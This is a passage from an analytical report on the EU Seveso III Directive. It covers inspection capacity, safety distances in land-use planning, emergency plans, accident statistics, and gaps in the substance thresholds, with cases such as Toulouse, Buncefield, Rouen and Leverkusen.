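Several member states reported that the COVID-19 pandemic also reduced inspections. The Commission expects the next round of reports, due in 2027, to show whether the effect was temporary. That round will use a simpler questionnaire with more standardised numbers, which may make the data more reliable but harder to compare with earlier figures.

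All these percentages count inspections but don't measure how thorough they were, so a morning in the site office counts as much as a week of tracing pipes.

### Enough inspectors?

After the September 2019 fire at Lubrizol's Rouen plant, France's environment minister promised 50% more checks on industrial sites by 2022 without extra staff. A Senate inquiry found this "not very realistic", according to L'Express' *Lubrizol : un rapport du Sénat dénonce les manquements de l'État* (2020). Unless the state frees inspectors from other work, 50% more visits would leave a third less time for each.

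*Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement* (2023), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, covers 2010 to 2022. According to an opposition member's written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the auditors found that the inspectorate had too few resources for its growing tasks, which now include biogas plants and other new kinds of site. The member also cited 50 recruits for a staff of about 1,600, shorter inspections, and a 38% fall in unannounced checks on discharges. A later budget amendment from the left-wing party La France insoumise also put the increase at about fifty inspectors, but out of some 3,300 staff working on risk prevention in 2026. Both texts come from opponents of the government and their staff totals differ, but in both the number of inspectors has grown far less than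 the promised number of inspections.

The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Bilan année 2024 de l'action de l'inspection des installations classées* (2025) reports 24,514 inspection visits in 2024, when France had 597 upper-tier and 702 lower-tier sites. One visit a year to each upper-tier site and one every three years to each lower-tier site would come to about 830 visits a year, or 3.4% of the total. In the Rhône department around Lyon, where DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2026) counted 41 Seveso sites and 558 inspections in 2025, the same minimum would be about 32 visits, under 6%. Seveso visits probably take much longer than average, but a country with this many inspections can meet the Directive's intervals even when its inspectors are overstretched.

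The shortage is therefore likely to affect how long inspectors stay and which other sites they neglect. Guidance from the regional office, DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2023), sets at least one inspection a year for upper-tier sites, but one every seven years for sites that need only a simplified registration. At a parliamentary hearing on the Rouen fire, a member of the Assemblée nationale said that the inspectorate had tried to protect visits to Seveso sites by reducing the others, and asked whether this had affected the companies next to Lubrizol. The concern is reasonable, because a fire can start in an ordinary warehouse and spread to the chemical plant beside it. Article 20 requires the inspection plan to list Seveso sites that outside hazards could endanger, but it sets no interval for inspecting such warehouses.

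## How do emergency planning and land-use planning handle the danger that remains?

Safeguards can fail even at a site that inspectors visit every year, so the Directive also aims to limit how many people an accident could reach and how badly it would harm them. Planning authorities control what is built near a site, and the operator and the emergency services prepare for a release.

### What Article 13 asks of planners

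Article 13 of the directive requires member states to control where new sites go, how existing sites change and what is built nearby, including housing, public places and transport routes that could cause a major accident or make one worse. A new road beside a tank could do both, because a lorry might hit the tank and drivers queuing on the road might be in the path of the gas.

Planning policies must also take account of the need, "in the long term", to maintain "appropriate safety distances" between Seveso sites and homes, public buildings, recreational areas and, as far as possible, major transport routes. The Directive does not specify these distances or a method for calculating them.

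Many European plants are older than these rules, and towns have grown up to their fences. For existing sites, Article 13 also provides for additional technical measures to keep the risk to people and the environment from increasing. If a town allows houses to be built closer to a chlorine tank, the operator may have to fit faster shut-off valves or hold less chlorine, which gives operators a reason to object to building plans nearby.

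Few planning officers are chemists, so member states must give them access to technical advice, either for each case or through general rules. The safety report provides the facts for upper-tier sites, while lower-tier operators must explain their risks when the competent authority asks. Residents must get an early chance to comment on a new site, a significant change or a building project that could increase the risk. The authority must then publish its decision, its reasons and how it took the comments into account.

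### Distance by harm or distance by likelihood

Planners can set a safety distance by choosing an accident and calculating how far away its heat, blast or gas could cause serious injury. For planners who lack details of a plant, German guidance sorts substances into four classes, with distances of 200, 500, 900 and 1,500 metres. The distance depends heavily on the accident chosen. The German distances assume a limited leak, and would be much longer if they assumed that the largest tank burst.

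The other way includes likelihood. For each accident, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency, *f*, by the probability, *p*, that it would kill a person at a given spot, and then adds the results:

risk at the spot = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + *f*₃*p*₃ + …

Joining points of equal risk on a map gives a contour. The Netherlands does not allow new homes, schools or hospitals where this risk exceeds 1 in a million a year, calculated for an imaginary person who stands there unprotected all year. Since 2024, Dutch law has also marked out areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people indoors, however unlikely it is. The Dutch system now uses both methods.

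Britain draws three contours, where HSE calculates the yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" or worse to be 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. A dangerous dose would severely distress everyone exposed, send some people to hospital and kill about 1%. Because most people would survive that dose, a British contour lies further from the plant than a Dutch one with the same number, which measures the risk of death.

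Even in Britain, HSE bases some zones on consequences rather than likelihood, mainly for flammable substances (Harper 2025, *Pipelines Risk Assessment in the HSE*). After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, it added a zone reaching 150 metres from the walls around the tanks at large petrol stores.

HSE compares the zone with the kind of building that a developer proposes:

| Proposed development | Inner zone (above 10 in a million) | Middle zone (1 to 10 in a million) | Outer zone (0.3 to 1 in a million) |
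|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Houses | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| Primary school or old people's home | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
| Football ground or large hospital | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

Workers are listed first in the table because they are usually fit and an employer can organise them quickly in an emergency. Small buildings can be placed a level lower, and large ones a level higher.

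HSE can only advise, and the local planning authority decides. An authority that wants to go against the advice must notify HSE, which can ask a minister to take over the decision but rarely does. In a year, HSE advises against permission in fewer than 300 of about 3,000 consultations.

The low number of objections partly reflects the policy's original aim. According to HSE's *About land use planning*, the expert committee set up after Flixborough accepted that clearing all the land around hazardous sites was not practicable, and wanted to reduce the number of people at risk. HSE therefore ignores existing buildings between the plant and a proposed development, since a second row of houses would still put more people in danger.

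### The same tank under both methods

Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) tanks show how differently the methods treat a safeguard. If a fire heats an above-ground LPG tank, the tank can burst and its contents can burn as a fireball. Covering the tank with earth shields it from fire.

*Guidance on Technical Land-Use Planning Advice* (2026), a consultation draft from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, puts the frequency of such a fireball at 3.5 in 10 million a year for a tank above ground and 1.05 in 10 million for a buried one. The second column below gives illustrative chances of death, as a heat calculation might give them, for a tank holding about 50 tonnes. The other columns multiply these chances by the Irish frequencies.

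| Distance from the tank | Chance that the fireball kills a person there | Yearly risk, tank above ground | Yearly risk, buried tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 95% | 3.3 in 10 million | 1.0 in 10 million |
| 220 m | 29% | 1.0 in 10 million | 0.3 in 10 million |
| 280 m | 3% | 0.1 in 10 million | 0.03 in 10 million |
| 300 m | 1% | 0.04 in 10 million | 0.01 in 10 million |

The Irish draft ends its outer zone where the risk of death falls to 1 in 10 million a year. For this fireball, burying the tank moves that boundary from 220 metres to 140. A planner who considers only the harm might draw the line at 300 metres, where the fireball would kill 1% of people. Burying the tank would not move that line, because the tank would still hold the same gas and could still produce the same fireball.

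Under the Dutch limit, the fireball alone would require no separation distance, because its risk is below 1 in a million even beside the tank. The distance would depend on more frequent accidents that reach less far. In the Irish draft, for example, a jet of burning gas from the tank's largest connection has an estimated frequency of 7 in 100,000 a year.

The real change in the Irish zone would also be less than 80 metres, because the draft reduces only the fireball frequency for a buried tank and leaves the frequencies of leaks, explosions and flash fires unchanged.

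HSA prefers to use likelihood because a distance based on harm already depends on an unstated judgement about likelihood. Whoever picks the accident has assumed that it is likely enough to worry about, but not so likely as to be unacceptable. The objection to HSA's method is that nobody knows the accident frequencies well, as the wide spread of estimates in the ASSURANCE exercise showed. If fireballs were ten times as frequent as HSA assumes, the outer boundary for the above-ground tank would move from 220 metres to 280.

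The draft deals with this by prescribing the frequencies. Two analysts should then draw nearly the same line, but both will be wrong if the prescribed figure is wrong. Prescribed frequencies also leave little room to give a particular operator credit for extra safety measures. HSA assumes that every LPG site already follows good practice, such as having a water deluge system or a protective coating on the tank. It says that few other measures would shrink the zones significantly at a reasonable cost, and mentions burying the tank as one possibility.

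The British method is similar. HSE assumes that the operator has already taken all reasonably practicable precautions, so a site's zones do not change when inspectors find a fault or the operator corrects it. The zones depend on the largest quantity that the site's planning consent allows, not the quantity it usually holds. An operator that halves its stock but keeps its old consent therefore keeps the same zones, even if the site has dropped a tier under the Directive. HSE sometimes takes a particular safeguard into account. For example, its specialists will reconsider an objection to a building near a pipeline if the pipe has thicker walls at that point.

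### How many people?

A risk contour shows the danger to one person at one spot, which is the same whether a cottage or a block of flats stands there. The Irish draft therefore adds a second test, which multiplies the frequency of an accident, in chances per million a year, by the number of people it would kill. The HSA calls the result the expectation value.

Suppose an accident with a 1 in a million chance of happening each year would kill everyone on a plot of land. Its value is the yearly chance in millionths multiplied by the number of deaths, so it is 20 for 20 residents and 3,000 for 3,000 spectators in a stadium. For a new development near an existing site, a value above 2,000 calls for a closer study, and HSA always advises against the development if the total exceeds 10,000. That limit corresponds to an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years (200 × 50), which Britain's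 HSE has proposed as intolerable.

The draft is also stricter with new sites than with existing ones. The operator of a new site may not expose members of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in a million, or people at nearby workplaces to one above 5 in a million. Near an existing site, HSA does not object to new houses where the risk is up to 10 in a million, which is ten times the public limit for a new site.

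Many small projects can have the same effect as one large project. Harper says HSE's advice is based largely on individual risk and leaves out the cumulative effect of developments. Under one British rule, HSE treats an extension that adds up to 10% to a building's population as one level less sensitive, which can turn an objection into approval. If ten successive extensions of 10% all qualified, the building would hold 2.6 times as many people as it did originally. HSE expects planning authorities to watch for developers who split a large project into small applications. HSA's draft allows its experts to object because of the cumulative effect.

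### A garden centre next to Merck

In a case from Darmstadt, Germany, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide how binding the safety distance is. The company Franz Mücksch wanted to replace a scrap-metal yard with a garden centre, about 250 metres from a Merck plant that used chlorine. Large shops, workshops and a hotel already stood nearby.

The city had no development plan for the area, so the German Building Code required the authority to permit a project that fitted its surroundings and met other requirements, such as healthy living and working conditions. The city gave preliminary permission, and Merck objected. An expert report then found that the whole plot lay inside the boundary it recommended around Merck's installations. Two German courts still sided with Mücksch, and the Federal Administrative Court referred the case to the CJEU.

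In *Land Hessen v Franz Mücksch OHG* (2011), the CJEU ruled that the obligation to "take account" of safety distances does not require an authority to refuse every public building inside them, rejecting the strictest reading, which Merck had supported. But a member state may not oblige an authority to approve such a building if nobody has assessed the danger, either in a development plan or in the individual decision. Even an official who has no discretion under national law must consider the distance.

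The ruling leaves the calculation of distances to the member states. The CJEU listed factors that may count, including the type of substance, the likelihood and consequences of an accident, how intensively the public would use the new building, and how easily emergency teams could reach it. Authorities may also weigh social and economic factors. Although likelihood is among the listed factors, the judgment does not require a country to give up distances based on harm.

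The judges also interpreted the words "in the long term" to mean that authorities must keep a safety distance where one exists and work towards one where it does not. They cannot impose a newly calculated distance on existing buildings. The judgment concerned the 1996 directive, but the present Article 13 keeps the same obligation in very similar words.

German courts then had to decide who sets the appropriate distance. In *Gartencenter in der Nachbarschaft eines Störfallbetriebs und Beurteilung auf unionsrechtskonformer Grundlage* (2012), the Federal Administrative Court held that technical experts can determine the distance from factors specific to the possible accident, and that courts can fully review the authority's figure. The commercial value of a garden centre can therefore be a reason to build within that distance, but not to shorten it.

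### France's plans for existing neighbourhoods

France went further than the Directive requires and decided to change some existing neighbourhoods. After the 2001 explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, a law of 30 July 2003 introduced technological risk prevention plans (PPRTs). The state draws them up for older upper-tier sites where an accident could harm people off-site.

Each plan starts from the accident scenarios in the operator's hazard study. Officials map the scenarios by probability, severity and speed, and the map determines which measures apply to each property. In the most dangerous areas, the authorities can expropriate owners. In somewhat less dangerous ones, owners can either stay or require the local authority to buy their homes. Further out, owners must reinforce their houses, for example with stronger windows or a room that keeps out gas. The plan also restricts or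 bans new building.

Safeguards can count for more in this system than in the British zones. Officials may leave a scenario off the map if its probability is below 1 in 100,000 a year and that figure rests on a passive barrier, such as a containment wall, or on at least two technical safeguards. If it rests on two safeguards, the probability must also stay below that limit when the analyst assumes that the better one fails 1 time in 100, so an operator cannot remove a scenario by claiming that one device is almost perfect.

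The state, the operator and the local authorities share the cost of buying homes, by default in equal thirds. They can also jointly pay for an extra safety measure at the plant if it costs less than the purchases it would avoid. Suppose 40 homes worth €200,000 each stand in the purchase zone, and buying them all would cost €8 million. If burying a tank for €3 million would take the homes out of that zone, the three parties could pay for that instead, and the residents could stay.

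Reinforcing a house is cheaper than buying it. French law limits compulsory work to 10% of the property's value and, for private owners, to €20,000. Under rules revised by Parliament in the 2010s, a tax credit covered 40% of the cost, and operators and local authorities paid at least 25% each. On €20,000 of work, the owner would have paid at most €2,000. Far more homes needed reinforcement than purchase, and many owners were slow to begin, so Parliament postponed the deadlines.

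The plans also took much longer than the five years the 2003 law allowed. The authorities had finished very few by 2008, and it took them until the early 2020s to approve nearly all of the roughly 390 plans. The delay shows how hard it is to create a safety distance once houses have been built. Refusing permission for a house costs the public little, but removing one requires a valuation, a buyer, money from three parties and often a court case.

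### Sites that endanger each other

Some Seveso sites are close to one another, so Article 9 deals with domino effects between them. The competent authority must use inspections and operators' notifications and safety reports to identify sites where these effects are possible, and can ask for more information. If it has information about the surroundings that an operator lacks, it must share what that operator needs.

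Suppose the LPG tank stands next to the well-protected chlorine depot from an earlier section, where a release would reach the neighbours once in 100,000 years. The LPG tank's largest connection produces a jet fire 7 times in 100,000 years. If one in seven of these fires broke the chlorine tank, it would add another release every 100,000 years, doubling the frequency. The depot's operator could not discover this added risk by examining only its own equipment.

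The two operators must therefore share information and plan for the combined hazard. They must also cooperate in informing the public and any neighbouring companies outside the Directive, and in supplying information for the external emergency plan. Article 9 does not require either operator to move a tank, so an authority that wanted this would have to rely on the general duty to take all necessary measures or on its planning powers.

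### Plans for the day of the accident

An upper-tier operator must consult its staff, including long-term subcontractors, about its internal emergency plan. The public concerned must have an early chance to comment on the external plan that the authorities write for the surrounding area. The plans name the people in charge and set out how to raise the alarm, coordinate the emergency services, inform the public and clean up afterwards. Operators and authorities must activate the plans when a major accident happens or when an uncontrolled event could reasonably lead to one.

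In a wind of 2 metres per second, gas from a leak would reach a garden centre 250 metres away in about two minutes. The fire brigade would probably not arrive by then, so customers' safety would depend on a siren and on staff who know to bring everyone indoors and close the windows. Protection therefore depends heavily on the safety instructions that people near upper-tier sites, including schools and hospitals, must receive in advance.

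According to the European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), people near 96% of upper-tier sites had received such information in 2022, up from 91% in the previous reporting period. Most member states kept the instructions available online, and only five used leaflets. A web page does little for residents who have never heard of the plant, because they are unlikely to look for it.

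In 2019–2022, 96% of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan or official permission to do without one. The other 4%, about 190 sites, were either breaches of the Directive or reporting mistakes. *Member States under a Strict Obligation to Draw Up External Emergency Plans* (2010), a note on a case that the Commission brought against Spain, explains that a country can break EU law by leaving even some of the relevant sites without a plan.

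Under Article 12(8), the authority may waive the emergency plan on the basis of the safety report. This is a rare case in which what the report contains can remove one of an upper-tier site's duties.

Article 14 suggests how strict the test for a waiver should be. When an authority grants a waiver to a site near a border, it must tell the neighbouring country that it has judged the site "incapable of creating a major-accident hazard beyond its boundary". Under this wording, a very reliable valve on a large chlorine tank would not justify a waiver, but a small stock in the middle of a very large site might.

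The reason authorities most often gave the European Commission for waiving an emergency plan was that an accident would not have consequences beyond the site boundary or would not threaten people or the environment, which matches this test. Some also cited the absence of vulnerable surroundings, or the fact that the dangerous substances were not always present. Vulnerable surroundings can appear later, when someone builds houses, so the authority would have to reconsider the waiver after each planning decision nearby. The argument about intermittent stock is weaker, because a depot that holds chlorine for only three months a year still needs a plan for those months.

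External plans, like internal ones, must be tested at least every three years. In 2022, 21% of the existing external plans had gone longer than that without a test, a worse result than in the previous period. Most countries blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, which made exercises difficult. Others mentioned a lack of staff or money, or said they had not received the information they needed for the plans. The pandemic is a plausible explanation for 2020 and 2021, but a shortage of staff or money will not end when the pandemic does. The Commission intends to investigate the countries with persistent problems and may start legal proceedings if the causes are structural.

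## Does counting tonnes pick out the right sites?

Counting tonnes only partly picks out the right sites. Upper-tier sites have had about three times as many recorded major accidents per site as lower-tier sites, so the method does identify many of the places where serious accidents happen. But the accident data are too incomplete to show whether the thresholds are at the right level, and some of Europe's worst accidents involved a hazard that was missing from Annex I or underrated there. Only Parliament and the Council can correct a threshold, and they took more than two years to do so after the Toulouse explosion of 2001.

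### How many major accidents?

A member state must report an accident to the Commission if, for example, it kills someone, does at least €2 million of damage on the site, or involves 5% of a substance's upper-tier quantity. The reports go into a database called eMARS, which the Joint Research Centre's Major Accident Hazards Bureau built up and the European Environment Agency is now responsible for.

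In its 2025 report, the European Commission counted 87 published events from 2019 to 2022, of which 62 were major accidents, 24 were near misses and one was an "other event". According to the Major Accident Hazards Bureau, near misses at EU sites are events that do not qualify as major accidents, and "other events" are usually transport accidents or reports from countries outside the EU.

The Commission concluded that the EU had 22 major accidents a year in this four-year period. The 62 major accidents in the published data average 15.5 a year, while all 87 events average 21.75. The Commission seems to have counted the near misses as accidents, which made its record look worse than it was in the published data.

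The lower figure is not reliable either. The database shows 16 major accidents in 2019, 16 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only 6 in 2022. Countries often publish a report only after investigations and court cases have ended, and the Commission puts the usual delay at six months to two years. *Lower tier sites* (Wood, 2023), a presentation from the Bureau, listed selected major accidents from 2022 and early 2023. Twenty-two of them happened in 2022, and only five of those had public reports in October 2023. Almost two years later, the Commission's chart still showed six for 2022. Replacing the 6 with 22 brings the four-year total to at least 78, or 19.5 a year.

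The Commission's text and charts also disagree about the harm.

| 2019–2022 | Text of the report | Chart in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 | 24 |
| Injuries | 155 | 96 |
| Accidents with major property damage | 35 | 27 |

The chart shows no deaths in 2021, although an explosion in Leverkusen killed seven people that July. For 2022 it shows 15 deaths, the same number as in the five accidents that Wood marked as public. Two other accidents on Wood's list, whose reports are unpublished, killed four more people. The chart therefore probably leaves out accidents whose files were not yet public. The text may include some of them, but the Commission does not explain why the text and chart differ.

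### Has the law reduced accidents?

Three Commission reports differ on the long-term trend. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)665* (2017) reproduces the first, and the European Commission published the second in 2021.

| Report | Years covered by the count | Major accidents recorded | Average per year | Commission's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2000–2014 | 421 | 28 | About 30 |
| 2021 | 2000–2018 | 442 | 23 | Under 25, for 2005–2015 |
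| 2025 | 2019–2022 | 62 | 15.5 | 22 |

The first two rows differ by only 21 accidents, which would mean about five a year from 2015 to 2018. The Commission warned that the data for 2016 to 2018 were probably incomplete. But according to Actu-Environnement's *Seveso 3*, a French news report of 2021, the Commission also announced that the number of accidents had settled at 25 a year over the same four years. Because reports arrive late, the most recent years look safer than they will once the records are complete.

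The Commission treats the low accident numbers as evidence that the Directive works, and its *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), a news article, reported that installations throughout Europe were operating more safely. Even a complete and falling count would not prove that the law caused the fall, because companies may have closed old plants, moved production abroad or bought better control systems for commercial reasons. British accidents have also dropped out of the statistics since Brexit.

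There is also no baseline from before the law. The first directive dates from 1982, and the Commission said in its 2017 report that statistically reliable accident data do not exist for the years before 1991. It argued instead that the number of accidents had stayed level while the number of sites grew. But part of that growth came from new member states and a wider list of substances. Adding sites that rarely have accidents lowers the accident rate per site without making any site safer.

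Chance also matters with numbers this small. If the true average were 18 accidents a year, most years would have between 10 and 26 even if safety did not change. Deaths vary even more, because one explosion can account for most of a year's total. According to the 2017 report, deaths had fallen since 2000 and nobody outside a site had died after 2004. The 2021 report recorded many more deaths for 2014 and 2015.

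Counting accidents also gives a small leak the same weight as the destruction of a refinery. Only 124 of the 490 events recorded from 2000 to 2014 had any information on economic or social losses, and most of that covered only immediate losses such as insured damage. The Commission applied a British model to the whole EU and estimated the yearly cost of accidents at several billion euros.

### Accidents in each tier

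About 70% of the major accidents from 2000 to 2014 happened at upper-tier sites. Those sites make up about 43% of the total, so the accident rate per site in the upper tier, relative to the lower, was about

(70 ÷ 43) ÷ (30 ÷ 57) ≈ 3.1.

The Commission says only that most accidents from 2019 to 2022 were at upper-tier sites. Wood's list has 22 accidents in 2022, 18 of them at upper-tier sites. Those 18 included all the fatal accidents, which killed 19 people. The other four were gas releases at lower-tier biogas plants. Natural events caused three of these, and the fourth came from an unrepaired crack in a gas store's roof.

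This would be expected if the thresholds picked out the more dangerous sites, but there are other explanations, such as the reporting rule. The amount of substance involved was the most common reason for reporting an accident in 2019–2022. For chlorine, the reportable amount is 1.25 tonnes, 5% of the upper-tier quantity. A site with 15 tonnes has to lose about 8% of its stock to reach that amount, while a site with 250 tonnes has to lose only 0.5%. The larger site will therefore appear in the database more often even if both are equally well run.

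Larger sites also have more tanks, pipes and deliveries, so more things can fail. If a site has twenty tanks that each leak once in 1,000 years on average, it will have a leak about every 50 years, even though each tank is no more dangerous than a single tank elsewhere.

The upper-tier duties also complicate the comparison, since safety reports and yearly inspections should reduce accidents. If they worked very well, upper-tier sites might have fewer accidents than lower-tier ones even if the thresholds had correctly picked out the more dangerous sites. The accident figures reflect both the danger a site started with and the effect of the law on it. Separating the two would require data on similar sites just above and just below a threshold. eMARS cannot provide this for the lower-tier threshold, because the reporting duty does not cover sites outside the Directive.

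Lower-tier sites' share of major accidents varies by industry. Since 2000, according to Wood, it has been 10% in general chemicals, 15% in fertilisers, 21% in pesticides, 42% in waste and 74% in power supply. The tier is a fair guide to where accidents happen in the traditional chemical industry but a poor one in the power sector, which is now the largest category of Seveso sites. The power figure may be high only because most power sites are lower-tier, but an authority that spent nearly all its time on the upper tier would still neglect the sites where most of that sector's accidents happen.

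### Thresholds rewritten after Enschede and Toulouse

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede, in the Netherlands, killing 23 people and injuring about 950. The Dutch commission of inquiry found that the company had stored more powerful fireworks than its permit allowed. Under the present annex, 100 tonnes of explosives in the mildest transport class make a site lower-tier, while the same weight in a more dangerous class makes it upper-tier. A site can therefore end up in the wrong tier if the operator misclassifies its stock, even if the tonnage is correct.

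On 21 September 2001, between 300 and 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 31 people. The material was off-specification, and the annex had no separate entry for it at the time. Today's entry sets the lower tier at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 50, so that warehouse alone would hold at least six times the upper-tier quantity. However, 300 tonnes of technical-grade ammonium nitrate would not reach even the lower tier today.

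AZF was already an upper-tier site, however, because it also held large amounts of other dangerous substances such as ammonia and chlorine. A stricter entry for rejected fertiliser would not have changed its tier, but it would have alerted the operator and the inspectors that this heap was a major hazard in its own right. The quantities in Annex I therefore also serve as warnings about single substances, and a wrong quantity can mislead people about part of a site even when the site is in the right tier.

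The Commission proposed new quantities less than three months after the Toulouse explosion. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012), the amendment changed the rules for ammonium nitrate, explosives, carcinogens and petroleum products, and was likely to move some sites from the lower tier to the upper. The EU published it in December 2003, and member states had until July 2005, more than five years after the Enschede explosion, to put it into national law.

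### Buncefield, Rouen and Leverkusen

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, was in the right tier when it had an accident on 11 December 2005. A tank overflowed with petrol because its gauge had stuck and a separate high-level switch failed to stop the flow. The petrol formed a vapour cloud, which exploded early that Sunday, injuring 43 people but killing nobody.

Buncefield was a top-tier site, the British term for upper-tier, so it had a safety report and regular inspections. But operators and authorities had expected the worst accident at such a depot to be a large pool of burning petrol. They had not foreseen an explosion of that strength in the open air, and the official investigators needed further research to explain it. Upper-tier operators have to write down their accident scenarios, but this does not help them identify an accident that nobody in the industry considers credible.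 Buncefield also weakens one of the reasons for the high petroleum threshold, that the industry's safety systems are highly standardised, because two of those standard systems failed on the same tank.

The Directive counts what one operator holds on one site, which was a problem at Rouen on 26 September 2019. A fire burned products at the Lubrizol plant, an upper-tier site, and in neighbouring warehouses that belonged to the logistics company Normandie Logistique and were not a Seveso site. More than 9,000 tonnes of products burned, over 4,000 of them in the warehouses. Some of the products in the warehouses belonged to Lubrizol but did not count towards its site's total. The two companies disputed where the fire had started. In 2020 France tightened its own rules for warehouses and their inventories.

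The Leverkusen explosion of 27 July 2021 took place at a waste treatment centre for the city's chemical park. Liquid chemical waste in a storage tank heated itself up, the pressure rose, and the tank burst. Seven people died and 31 were injured.

A waste company has to classify mixtures from many customers and relies on their descriptions, so it knows less about what is in its tanks than a chlorine producer does. For reactive waste, the storage temperature can matter more than the tonnage, because contents that are stable at one temperature may react out of control at a slightly higher one. But Annex I mostly leaves out temperature, except for flammable liquids.

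### Stock just under a threshold

A site with 24.9 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, while one with 25 tonnes is in the upper tier and needs a safety report and emergency plans. The two sites are almost equally dangerous, but the extra paperwork gives operators a reason to stay just below 25 tonnes.

As the European Commission interprets the rules, operators cannot avoid a threshold's requirements by the simplest methods, such as splitting stock between several tanks or similar chemicals, or exceeding the threshold only briefly.

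Dividing the stock between companies is harder to prevent. If two firms on adjoining plots each hold 9 tonnes of chlorine, neither reaches the lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes, although a single firm holding all 18 tonnes would. The rules on domino effects do not cover this case, because they apply only between Seveso sites. If one parent company controls both firms, an authority might be able to treat them as one operator, depending on how national law defines "operator".

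The EU's published statistics do not show how often operators do any of this, because the Commission's reports give the number of sites in each tier but not how close their stocks are to the thresholds. The evidence for the upper-tier threshold already exists, because every lower-tier operator has to notify its quantities. If avoidance were common, the notifications would show many chlorine sites with 23 or 24 tonnes and few with 25 or 26. The same test is much harder at the lower-tier threshold, because firms just below it do not have to notify anyone under the Directive.

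Such a cluster would not necessarily be a problem. A firm that cuts its stock from 27 tonnes to 24 reduces the size of its worst possible accident, which is one purpose of the thresholds. The cut is less useful if the firm pays a warehouse next door to store the other 3 tonnes.

### Sites below every threshold

Some accidents happen at sites that hold far less than a qualifying quantity. In October 2003 a barn caught fire at Saint-Romain-en-Jarez, a village in the French department of Loire. A few tonnes of ammonium nitrate fertiliser that the farmer had stored in the barn exploded, injuring more than twenty people, most of them firefighters. The lower-tier quantity for fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tonnes, hundreds of times more than the barn held.

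A threshold low enough to include that barn would cover a large share of Europe's farms, more than any inspectorate could visit. The Directive leaves such sites to other laws by design. As a result, firefighters may arrive at a burning building with no safety report, no emergency plan and no list of what is inside.

Another gap is that the annex leaves out some materials that can explode. In 1997 a grain silo exploded at Blaye, near Bordeaux, and killed 11 people. Grain dust in the air can explode, but the EU's classification system does not count grain as a dangerous substance, so a silo can hold any amount without becoming a Seveso site. France regulates large silos under its own law on hazardous installations. Elsewhere, protection for people near silos depends on the country.

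### When a substance changes category

Reclassifying a chemical under CLP, the EU's classification law, can change a site's tier automatically, as the European Commission recognised when it proposed the current Directive.

Suppose a factory holds 30 tonnes of a toxic liquid that the Directive does not list by name, and no other dangerous substances. If the liquid is in category H2, which starts at 50 tonnes, the Directive does not apply to the factory. If new tests move the liquid to H1, where the lower tier starts at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 20, the same 30 tonnes put the factory straight into the upper tier. Moving the liquid from H1 to H2 would release the factory from every duty under the Directive, again with no change in the amount it holds.

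There is a good argument for this, since the liquid was just as poisonous before the tests and the new tier corrects a mistake. But CLP exists mainly to tell people who handle a chemical how it could harm them. Its categories show how small a dose is dangerous, but not how readily a liquid evaporates or how far a cloud would travel, and both matter greatly in a major accident. Substances with their own entries in Part 2 are less affected, and they keep their quantities when their category changes.

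Companies can also classify the same substance differently, because the EU has fixed a common classification for only some substances. For the rest, each manufacturer or importer classifies its own product. If two suppliers disagree, two customers holding the same tonnage of the same liquid could end up in different tiers.

### Batteries and hydrogen

In its 2025 report, the Commission called the safety of batteries and hydrogen, particularly in warehouses and storage, a critical concern. Hydrogen has a clear entry in Annex I, but lithium-ion batteries have none.

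A lithium-ion battery contains a flammable liquid and metal compounds, and when it burns it can give off toxic gases such as hydrogen fluoride. But a battery is a manufactured article, and CLP classifies substances and mixtures, with explosives as the main exception among articles. In its published answers, the Commission likewise counts an article's contents only for explosives and fireworks. On a literal reading, then, a warehouse full of intact batteries may hold no dangerous substances that count under Seveso.

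Battery materials do not fit the annex neatly either. Nickel compounds in powder form have one of its lowest thresholds, but the Commission has confirmed that this entry covers only the five compounds it lists. The mixed oxides of nickel, manganese and cobalt in many batteries are not among them, so they count only if their own classification puts them in another category.

An authority could still bring a battery store under the directive through the rule on dangerous substances that may foreseeably form when a process or storage gets out of control. If burning batteries release 100 grams of hydrogen fluoride per kilowatt-hour of capacity, which is within the range found in laboratory tests, a fire through 50 megawatt-hours of batteries would generate 5 tonnes. That is the lower-tier quantity for a gas of that toxicity, and several European storage sites have more capacity than that. But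 the gas would escape over hours or days, and a fire might not spread to every container, so two authorities could disagree about whether the directive covers the same store.

National guidance fills part of the gap. The Netherlands has separate PGS 37 guidelines for battery storage systems and for warehouses that hold lithium batteries, with safety measures that don't depend on a site's tier. Operators can follow such guidelines without settling whether a battery is a substance, but the guidelines don't impose the Directive's duties on public information or external emergency planning.

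The Directive's thresholds for hydrogen, 5 and 50 tonnes, apply to the amount held on site, but many new hydrogen plants make large amounts and store little. A 100-megawatt electrolyser, which splits water with electricity, makes roughly 2 tonnes an hour. If it feeds a pipeline and keeps only an hour's output on site, it is outside the Directive despite producing nearly 50 tonnes a day. If the owner adds a store for three hours' output, the plant becomes lower-tier. The amount on site limits how much could burn in a single accident, but it doesn't measure the risk of leaks from compressors, seals and pipes, which a plant has even if its store is small.

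### Who can change the quantities?

Article 25 of the Directive allows the European Commission to adapt Annexes II to VI to technical progress by delegated act, provided that the changes do not substantially alter anyone's obligations. These annexes cover matters such as the contents of safety reports and emergency plans. This power does not cover Annex I, which lists the substances and their quantities. The Commission later reported that it had not used the power in the first five years.

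Parliament and the Council kept the power to amend Annex I, which protects operators and residents from having the scope of the law changed without a vote. A new entry for batteries would therefore need a full legislative procedure, like the one that followed Toulouse. The Commission cannot change the 5-tonne quantity for category H1 but, oddly, it can put a site in the upper tier by updating the CLP classification table to move a substance into H1.

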